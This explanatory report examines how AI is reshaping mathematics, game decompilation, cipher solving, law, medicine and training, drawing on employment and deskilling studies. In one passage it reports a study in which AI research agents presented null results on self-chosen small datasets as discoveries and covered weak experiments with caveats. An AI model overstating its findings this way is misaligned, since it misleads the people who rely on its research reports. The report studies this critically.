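Some solutions may also be wrong. Earlier in September, *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported that Claude took 44 minutes to solve a 370-year-old cipher. One of the first comments linked to an attempted refutation. The cipher is only two lines of numbers, and the shorter a message is, the more keys will produce plausible text.

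Historians lose much less than hobbyists do, because the decoded letter gives them a new source, while the hobbyists' whole aim was to decode it. Church says that ciphers like this one often go unread because historians have more important problems.

### Rebuilding old games

Game decompilers try to turn a finished game's machine instructions back into source code that a person can read and change. In matching decompilation, their code must compile to exactly the original instructions with the original tools. This is hard because two lines of code can do the same thing and still compile differently. A moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years.

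A computer can check a match with certainty, so AI agents can keep trying until they succeed. But code that matches exactly may still be unreadable. A developer whom Willison quotes wrote that good code should also look like something a programmer of the period could have written. That developer's work on the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2 sped up greatly in December 2025 after a switch to a newer Claude model.

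The website decomp.dev tracked such projects from 2024 and displayed their progress bars to encourage volunteers (Rétrologie, *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*). On 15 October 2026 its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it was closing because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken" (Koebler 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

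Encounter accepts that AI can speed up the work a great deal if people guide it and review the code, but objects to how others used it. Some made "hostile forks", copies of a volunteer project that they had AI finish without contributing anything back. Others rushed out barely working versions of a game while volunteers were still decompiling it. Encounter could no longer tell which projects people were leading, and said the progress bars had become a "hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to use up AI credits.

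Koebler lists several reasons for decompiling a game, such as running it on a modern computer, modifying it, preserving it, or finding glitches that help in speed-running (finishing a game as fast as possible). People with these aims now get what they want sooner, but those who decompiled games for the challenge, or for the company of others doing the same, have lost something. According to *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026), some decompilation communities had given up altogether by November.

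### Contests and unsolved problems

People still pay to watch Go because a match is a contest between two people, and stronger programs don't determine which of them will win. People watch sprinters for the same reason, although cars are faster. Each match starts from an empty board, so there is always a new contest to watch. AI has also made Go easier to follow. Broadcasts show a program's estimate of who is winning, so beginners can see immediately when a champion blunders.

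Each solved cipher leaves one fewer for anyone else to solve first. People enjoy puzzles that others have already solved, such as crosswords, but a crossword solver doesn't hope to be the first. An amateur could ignore Church's solution and spend a month on the Napoleonic letter, but the result would be something anyone can already look up.

Organisers can keep AI out of a contest, but nobody can control its use on a collection of unsolved problems, because anyone can work on one privately and publish the answer. The volunteers on decomp.dev could not prevent this, and neither could the research group in the MIT survey whose visitor broke the agreement not to use AI.

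Research mathematics mostly resembles cipher solving. Credit goes to the first person to solve a problem, good problems are scarce, and no one can stop outsiders from trying. The Olympiad is more like Go, since students have as much reason to compete as they did before AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but no one earns a salary by competing in it.

Mathematicians are still better off than cipher solvers, because a theorem usually raises further questions, while the supply of Napoleonic letters to decipher is limited. AI can try those further questions too. But many mathematicians say they want understanding more than answers. If so, a solved problem still leaves them work to do, as a decoded letter does for a historian.

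Go also has a stock of knowledge. Beheim suggests thinking of the game as a collaborative problem that people have been working on for almost two thousand years, and AI now leads that work. Professionals learned from it within a couple of years because whoever understood the new ideas first could use them to win the next match. A mathematician who spends a year understanding an AI proof may get new research ideas, but can't use them to win a match, and under present rules may have nothing from that year that a hiring committee would count.

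## Will other professions follow mathematics?

Tens of millions of people work in law, software, medicine and finance, and some mathematicians expect them to go through what mathematics went through in 2026. At the July congress in Philadelphia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested to Howlett that mathematicians could be "the canary in the coal mine" for many other kinds of work. Miners took canaries underground because poisonous gas affects a small bird before it affects a person, so the comparison assumes that other professions are exposed to AI in the same way as mathematics.

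### The argument for spread

The same model serves every profession, and the same training methods work in each, provided that someone or something can tell which of the model's attempts at a task succeeded. Some therefore argue that mathematics came first only because a machine can grade its results, and that other professions will follow as developers find ways to grade theirs.

Gamburd gives other reasons why mathematics came first, besides the automatic checking that Lean provides. Mathematicians write everything down, so a model can reach the whole frontier of the subject through text. And since the Enlightenment, educated people have associated mathematics with reason, so a machine that succeeds there looks more intelligent than one that writes good contracts. But he also calls mathematics the only field of such importance in which a machine can learn at scale, without a human judge,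 whether it has succeeded. If he is right, the lack of such feedback in other professions should slow progress there.

In the declaration that Tao posted, the Fields medallists write of "a general threat to intellectual work", but they mean a slightly different danger. They say that in many fields, the years of training that lead to a final product also develop understanding and the ability to ask new questions. AI increasingly delivers the product directly. This could happen in a profession where nobody loses a job and no machine can check anything, so the medallists could be right even if the argument that other professions will follow mathematics is wrong.

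The word "only" in that argument is doubtful. Checking helps both when a developer trains a model and when somebody uses the result. In training, developers can partly make up for a missing checker by spending money. For example, they can pay lawyers to mark legal answers, or have another model mark them against criteria that lawyers wrote. This marking costs more and rewards answers that merely look right, but it still improves the model.

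Spending more money helps much less when somebody wants to use the result. In October, OpenAI's model failed on about 91 per cent of the 4,000 problems it tried, and the release was still remarkable because the company could discard the failures. Suppose a model drafts 100 contracts, and 5 of them contain a clause that won't hold up in court. No program can pick out the 5, so a lawyer has to read all 100. The model might make fewer mistakes than most lawyers and still save much less work than people would expect from its accuracy.

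### Eight cases compared

The entries in this table are rough judgements from the history of each field.

| Field | Automatic checking | Work in text or code | Cost of an error | Licence needed | Demand grows as price falls | Practitioners value the doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Yes, once formalised | Yes | Low | No | Barely, as few people buy theorems | Strongly |
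| Language-technology research | Partly, by benchmarks | Yes | Low | No | Yes, so far | Some do |
| Software | Partly, by tests | Yes | Low to very high | No | Probably | Some do |
| Radiology | No | Images | High | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Translation | No | Yes | Usually low | Rarely | Not enough to protect pay | Many do |
| Go | Yes, someone wins | Moves on a board | None | No | Does not apply | Strongly |
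| Historical ciphers | Mostly | Yes | None | No | No, the stock is limited | Strongly |
| Game decompilation | Yes, exact match | Yes | None | No | Does not apply | Many do |

AI overtook people fastest at breaking ciphers, playing old games and proving theorems. In these areas, a machine can check the results at least in part, mistakes harm hardly anyone, and no rule requires a qualified person to sign off on the results. Radiology differs on all three points, and radiologists' pay is still rising.

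Translators were losing work to machines years before mathematicians were, even though no program can tell whether a translation is right. They had already produced vast numbers of texts in two languages, which gave developers examples to imitate, and many customers accept a rough version. Imitation can produce a good translation of a new letter, but imitating old proofs doesn't usually settle a question that has defeated everyone who wrote them. An automatic checker therefore seems to matter most when the work has to go beyond what people have already done. Much professional work doesn't, so the case for AI spreading is stronger for routine contracts and reports than for research in fields without a checker.

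Eight cases can't show which feature matters most, because several tend to occur together. Radiologists are licensed, their errors are dangerous and demand for their work is growing, so nobody can say which of these has protected them. The features can also change. General-purpose models now read images, and a government could drop the rule that a doctor must read each scan. The last column is little help in predicting whether AI will take over the work, but it helps explain why higher pay wouldn't fully console a mathematician or translator whose job had become checking AI's output.

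### Research without an answer key

AI research is a good test of how much automatic checking matters, because a program can score some of its tasks but not others. Agents have already beaten experts at some of the scored tasks, such as improving the training of a small language model.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents do research without a score to work toward. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

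The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to those the human researchers had taken. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small data sets they had made up or chosen by hand, and presented the lack of an effect as a discovery. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

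The agents also had a checker of a sort, since their instructions told them to send drafts to AI reviewers. Across dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. The agents needed a better experiment, but they responded by adding caveats. Knowing that they had failed didn't help them much, which counts against the idea that checking is all that separates mathematics from other research.

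Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading text written by an AI system. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Researchers can also give agents AI research tasks that a program scores. In PostTrainBench, for example, agents have a fixed time to adapt small language models to answer questions, and a program then measures how well those models perform. Kirgis and colleagues note that such tests are objective and repeatable but cover only work for which people can decide in advance how to measure success.

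Some scores also take much longer to obtain than others. Algebra software can test a proposed counterexample in moments, while a researcher who wants to test a training method has to train a model with it. An agent has time for only a few such attempts, so it has to choose them well. Many questions outside mathematics are also slow to test. To find out whether a drug works, for example, a company has to run a trial that may take years.

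### Mathematicians' supposed edge

Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, and the results may differ, since statements about what AI can't do have become outdated this year. One example is from August, when the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that experienced mathematicians still had abilities that AI lacked. They wrote that AI's successes were either counterexamples or applications of known techniques that experts hadn't thought to use on those problems, and that none had required an extensive new theory. They expected AI to acquire this kind of creativity too, and guessed that it would be "sooner rather than later".

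According to Gamburd, Gowers had made a similar observation that month and had proposed a test in which AI would have to prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but later come to seem "beautiful and natural". Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, wants a stricter test. He would give a model no outside data or theory and ask it whether a famous conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. He expects it to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that people built over generations.

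By the end of November, AI had contributed to proofs of many positive results, including the Riemann hypothesis. The essay's description of how AI works may still be accurate. The Riemann proof began with Alpöge's combination of two ideas and, if Nuccio is right, uses known number theory on an enormous scale. Nobody can yet say whether it also contains a new theory, because most of the argument exists only as code. But the essay's reassurance no longer holds, since combining known ideas was enough to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and most professional work needs less originality than that. It also wouldn't help anyone's career if AI failed Sarnak's test, because the models that companies sell are trained on the literature.

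### Easy tasks and expert tasks

AI that can do part of a job may help or harm the people who hold it. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that this depends on whether the machine takes the job's easy tasks or its expert ones. They developed the argument using four decades of American data, before the latest models existed.

Their model ranks tasks by how much expertise they need, and someone who can do one task can also do any task ranked below it, but not necessarily those above. A job is a bundle of tasks, and everyone who holds it must do all the tasks in the bundle that no machine does. Tasks are bundled because some are hard to hand over to someone else. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses because only they know why each expense was necessary.

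If a machine takes over an occupation's easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people can do it, so employment falls and pay rises. If the machine takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the example of an occupation that loses 25 per cent of its tasks, where either result is possible depending on which tasks are lost.

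Suppose a town has 100 tax preparers who each work 36 hours a week. A tax return takes four hours: one to type in the figures, two for routine checks, and one to decide which doubtful deductions to claim. The last hour requires real expertise. Each preparer completes 9 returns a week at $100 per return and earns $900. For simplicity, assume preparers keep the whole fee and software is free.

| | Before | Software does the typing | Software judges the deductions |
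|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per return | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Preparers | 100 | 80 | 130 |
| Returns per week | 900 | 960 | 1,560 |
| Price per return | $100 | $95 | $60 |
| Weekly pay | $900 | $1,140 | $720 |

In both cases the software saves an hour, so each preparer can complete 12 returns a week. When the software does the typing, 20 fast typists who are weak on deductions lose their jobs, and the other 80 preparers earn 27 per cent more. When the software judges the deductions, any careful person can do the rest. Thirty newcomers join, competition pushes the price down to $60, and pay falls by 20 per cent, although there are more jobs. Customers benefit in both cases.

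Autor and Thompson compare two clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over mainly the simpler tasks of bookkeepers and accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. The number of these clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks and left counting and stocking. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

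The same pattern held across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured how expert a task was from the words in its official description, counting rare words specific to a trade or science as signs of expertise. Separately, they found that occupations that lost tasks shrank and those that gained tasks grew. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because clerks became so productive that employers needed no more of their work.

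The model explains software and radiology fairly well. Agents took over much of the easier coding, which helps experienced engineers and leaves fewer openings for beginners. The most useful radiology software drafts reports and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. In translation, the machine took over the expert part of the work. Pay fell and less skilled people entered the field, as the model predicts, but American employment fell too.

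Mathematics fits the model less well. AI now does the expert part of the work, so someone with a subscription can produce a theorem, just as inventory clerks needed less training once computers took over the hard parts of their job. The model would therefore predict more people working as mathematicians for less money, but it assumes that customers buy a lot more when the price falls. Hardly anyone buys theorems, so cheaper proofs could lower mathematicians' standing without creating any jobs.

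The same task can also be expert work in one job and routine in another. Writing a short program might be the hardest thing a junior programmer does all week, but a chore for a biologist with data to analyse. An AI model that writes the program makes the biologist's work more valuable and the programmer's less so. In their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson argue that the same technology can raise barriers to elite occupations while opening others to more people.

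### What employment records show

If other professions are following mathematics, the first signs should appear among young workers, because they do the tasks that AI does best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such signs in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

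There was no widespread loss of jobs in the sample. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups.

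Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed, which doesn't match Autor and Thompson's prediction about wages, although companies change salaries more slowly than hiring plans.

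Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed in January, after an earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues appeared. The August revision addresses some of the likely objections. The gap between AI-exposed and other jobs remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. High rates therefore can't easily explain all of it, as they might have when the decline of young software developers first became known. But some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it is smaller when the researchers allow for differences in education between occupations. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers present their findings as early descriptive signs and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

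In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks, according to *Generative AI*, an October study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

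However, fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively had much the same total employment as other firms. Suppose 15 people a year used to leave an office of 100 and the employer replaced them all. If only 10 now leave, the office still has 100 people but five fewer openings a year. Existing staff are as secure as before, and the loss falls on people looking for their first job.

In Canada, the evidence that AI is reducing employment is weaker. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study by the same agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in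 jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), which suggests that the job market is weak for young Canadians in general.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers in those occupations leave or lose their jobs about as often as workers elsewhere. But it dates the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some countries, though none of the three shows a change as abrupt as the one in mathematics.

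### Law, theoretical physics and economics

The comparisons so far suggest different outcomes for three fields that do much of their work in text.

No program can fully check a lawyer's work. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, but it can't determine whether an argument will persuade a judge. Mistakes are expensive, and in most countries only a licensed lawyer may represent someone in court. Qualified lawyers' work will therefore probably change as radiologists' has, with AI doing more of it and a person signing the result. Standard contracts and document review, which often need no signature, will probably change as translation has. Searching for precedents is routine for a partner but expert work for a trainee, so Autor and Thompson's model would predict higher pay for experienced lawyers and fewer jobs for new ones.

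Court cases support the part of the prediction about responsibility. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. Holding lawyers responsible protects their jurisdiction, much as malpractice insurers protect radiologists'. The filings also show that many lawyers already let AI do their research. They are not evidence about jobs, however, and the prediction would be wrong if firms used AI heavily but kept recruiting graduates at the same rate as before.

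AI will probably take over calculations in theoretical physics almost as fast as it took over proofs, because physicists can check many calculations against known special cases. Whether a theory describes nature still depends on experiments, which AI cannot speed up by reasoning. In February 2026, Andrew Strominger of Harvard and four coauthors, two of them at OpenAI, published a formula for a way that gluons, the particles that bind the insides of protons, can interact. Physicists had generally assumed that the quantity it gives was zero. The team worked out small cases by hand, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the general formula, and another OpenAI model proved it. This fits the prediction, though it is a single result from a team that included employees of the model's developer. The Navier–Stokes proofs also fit, because they show that the equations can break down, but learning what a real fluid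 does under those conditions still requires observation.

AI will probably affect economists who prove theorems about markets in the same way as it affects mathematicians. But most economists now work with data, and much of their skill lies in choosing a fair comparison. If agents behave as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' study of machine-learning research, they will probably take over the programming and data cleaning but choose comparisons badly. Machine-learning research is only a stand-in for economics, but it also requires a researcher to decide what evidence would settle a question.

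The work of Brynjolfsson and colleagues on young workers shows why a program couldn't make that decision for them. Their headline figure was 13 per cent with data to July 2025 and 16 per cent two months later, when they adjusted for changes that affected whole firms. They now prefer a simpler comparison, which gives 15 per cent for July 2025 and 19 per cent for June 2026. Each figure is calculated correctly, but economists can reasonably disagree about which one best describes the job market. A careless economist could have an AI agent run a hundred versions of the analysis in an afternoon and publish the most striking one, and a referee would have nothing like Lean to catch it.

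## What happens to expertise when AI does the work

To catch that careless economist, a referee would need to know which comparisons are fair, and economists learn this mostly by making comparisons themselves. Once AI agents do that work, experienced people could get worse at a skill they no longer use, beginners might never acquire it, and after some years too few people might be able to judge what AI produces. Researchers have begun to measure the losses among experts and beginners, which they call deskilling. The possible shortage of people able to judge AI's work is still mostly a matter of economic theory.

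### Doctors who got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients are better protected when their doctor finds adenomas more often. AI software can mark anything in the video that looks like a growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who had got used to AI performed without it. Four Polish clinics adopted the software at the end of 2021 and then turned it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had about 28 years of experience on average,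 found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier schedule might have left the doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may only have changed their habits. The later patients were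 also slightly younger, and adenomas are much rarer in people under 60. The fall in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for tiredness.

Budzyń and colleagues also report that when the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software has raised the rate by about 8 points. Part of the fall therefore probably comes from something that affected every examination, such as the workload or the mix of patients, rather than from a loss of unaided skill. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the trials overstated the benefit because doctors in the trials' unassisted groups had also got used to AI.

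In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
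|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after AI differed from its results before by more than chance could explain. Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the effect may wear off. If so, the Polish doctors had become less watchful but had not lost the ability to see adenomas. The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss among the less experienced doctors, though, because they were on average about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and the extra practice could have hidden it.

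The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of lost skill after the use of AI. In a letter about that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as inspecting the blind spots of the bowel. They think this does harm only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend having doctors regularly work with the AI turned off, and measuring each doctor's performance with and without it. Professional Go players practise without AI in every match, which may help explain why they improved after AlphaGo.

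### Learning with the answer at hand

Unlike the experienced doctors, a beginner has no skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when programmers use AI while learning something new. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen was on a fellowship there, so they had no commercial reason to want a result unfavorable to AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. Anthropic describes the programmers as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

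In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a Python library. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer on request. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged about 50 per cent and the group that had worked by hand about 65 per cent. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 per cent, but their reported difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is 15 per cent.) The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into and fixed more errors while working, which is probably how they learned.

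Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they used it.

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
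| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people in the last three rows learned at least as much as those without AI, and took no longer. But these groups are tiny, and people weren't assigned to them, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it shows little about what people would remember a year later.

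Keeping people from using AI was difficult, even for an hour. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of those told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, despite sterner warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a larger trial in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils were given different help with mathematics practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions from teachers to give hints without revealing the answer. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised with their assigned help, and then they sat an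 exam on similar problems without help (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

On the practice problems, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those with textbooks. Most GPT Base users had asked for the answer, and GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time. They still believed they had learned as much as everyone else.

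GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in having the correct solutions, so some of the damage may have come from copying wrong answers rather than from skipping the work. Current models would make far fewer mistakes at this level, which reduces that source of harm but gives pupils more reason to copy.

These trials don't show that AI must harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares them with a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system judged their attempts and gave advice. Participants improved on most measures by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. A much smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that colonoscopy trainees who had learned with AI detection did better later when they worked independently. In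 both cases the learner still did the work and AI commented on it.

So beginners can learn well with AI if it leaves the difficult part to them. But a pupil with homework due, or a junior employee with a deadline, has a strong incentive to ask for the answer, and the Turkish pupils couldn't tell that doing so had harmed their learning. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, a June 2026 working paper raises the concern that students are making this "cognitive surrender" in writing and science as well as in mathematics. Koberda's plan for the mathematics PhD includes periods without AI for this reason.

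### Who pays for training

Even a beginner willing to do the hard work of learning needs a teacher, and teaching takes up experienced people's time, which is expensive. In many professions, juniors cover that expense by doing simple work for less than it is worth. A trainee lawyer, for example, reads thousands of documents for a case and in return gets to watch how a partner runs it.

Employers can't easily pay for the training. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that when a skill is useful everywhere, a trained worker can leave for a rival that spent nothing on training and can therefore offer a higher salary. So the trainee has to pay. Few 23-year-olds have the money, and few can borrow it, since a skill can't serve as collateral for a loan.

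Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo analysed this bargain in a 2017 paper. An expert who teaches everything at once loses the apprentice, so the expert passes the knowledge on slowly. In their model, the expert profits most by first teaching the apprentice just enough to produce 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what a fully trained person could. The expert then teaches the rest gradually, which makes the apprenticeship longer than necessary.

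In a more recent model, AI has two opposite effects on apprenticeships. It does the simple work, so apprentices have less to offer in exchange for training. It may also make people with some expertise more productive, which makes training more valuable. The apprenticeship survives only if the second effect offsets the first.

Suppose a law firm trains a junior for two years. Each year it pays a $60,000 salary and spends $30,000 worth of senior lawyers' time on teaching.

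| | Before AI | AI does the simple work | AI also makes second-year trainees more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the trainee's first year | $90,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of the trainee's second year | $90,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Firm's cost over two years | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Firm's gain or loss | $0 | −$160,000 | $30,000 |

Before AI, the firm breaks even on a trainee. Then software does the document work for $10,000 a year, so the firm now saves only that much by having a trainee do it. It loses $160,000 and stops hiring. Yet if the training raised the trainee's later pay by $40,000 a year, the extra pay would cover that loss in four years. The training would still be worthwhile, but nobody is in a position to pay for it.

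In the last column, a trainee who has learned enough in the first year to supervise the software is worth $200,000 in the second, so hiring is profitable again, but only if the trainee stays. A rival could offer much more than $60,000 after the first year. The firm's best defence is to save its most valuable teaching for the end of the training, as in the 2017 model.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide models an economy in which young workers learn skills by working beside experienced ones. If AI takes over entry-level tasks, output rises immediately, but fewer young people learn from current experts, and their generation later has less to teach the next. The firm that automates gets the benefit, while much of the cost falls on employers and workers decades later, who have no say in the decision. Ide estimates very roughly that this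 could reduce American growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, leaving the economy 1.5 to 10 per cent smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. AI assistants that give beginners expert advice could make up part of the loss, but they could also weaken the incentive to learn by doing.

The decline in junior hiring in software fits both models, though AI may not be its only cause. Mathematics fits them less well. Many American doctoral students pay for their training by teaching calculus classes and marking homework, and their theorems bring in hardly any money. AI that proves theorems therefore doesn't take away their funding, but AI that does their teaching and marking might. This is another reason the future of mathematicians depends so much on teaching.

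### Knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar present a mathematical model of how people learn. They describe how a whole community could lose knowledge even though each member behaves sensibly.

To make good decisions, people in the model need general knowledge, which the whole community shares, and specific knowledge about their own situation. Someone who works on their own problem also adds a little to general knowledge. For example, a programmer whose software keeps crashing might spend an afternoon finding the cause and then post an explanation on a site such as Stack Overflow, where thousands of others can use it.

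If an AI agent fixes the crash in a minute, the programmer is better off, but nobody posts an explanation. When enough people do the same, the public stock of explanations shrinks and goes out of date. The next programmer then finds it harder to work out a problem without AI and is more likely to ask the agent too. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that if AI is accurate enough, and people readily cut back their own effort in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the AI's advice on each problem remains good.

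In the model, more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point, beyond which it makes them worse off. Better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn always help. This is an argument for projects such as Mathlib, the shared library of formal proofs.

The model shows what could happen under certain assumptions, but it contains no data on whether people respond this way. It assumes that only human effort adds to general knowledge, which is clearly false in mathematics if general knowledge means the stock of proved theorems. That stock is growing faster than ever, and AI systems added hundreds of theorems to the literature in October alone. But if general knowledge means what living mathematicians understand, the model describes much the same danger as Gowers's comparison with a pandemic that kills all mathematicians and leaves their papers intact.

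### Whether AI can check AI

All this matters only if society still needs human experts, and the usual reason given is that someone has to check the AI's work. Koberda points out that almost anyone can get a subtly wrong argument out of an AI model, but finding the mistake may take years of training. Shen and Tamkin's results add to the concern, because the people who had relied on AI were worst at finding errors.

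For many purposes, AI will soon check AI's work better than any person can. Lean already checks formal proofs more reliably than any referee. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI thinks that AI is better than people at finding errors in code, and readers used AI models to find problems in a 940-page draft proof within hours. A profession that justifies its future by claiming to check work better than AI will probably be proved wrong, perhaps within a few years.

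But a second checker can be useful without being better than the first. Suppose an AI checker catches 95 of every 100 mistakes and always misses the same kind. Running it again would catch none of the remaining five. A person who catches 60% of mistakes of every kind would catch about three of them. Koberda calls this "epistemic redundancy", meaning that people have their own grounds for questioning what a machine concludes. Models from different companies could provide some of it too, but they learn from much the same text and may miss the same mistakes. The benefit disappears if the person stops looking because the AI is usually right, as the doctors reading mammograms with computer prompts seem to have done.

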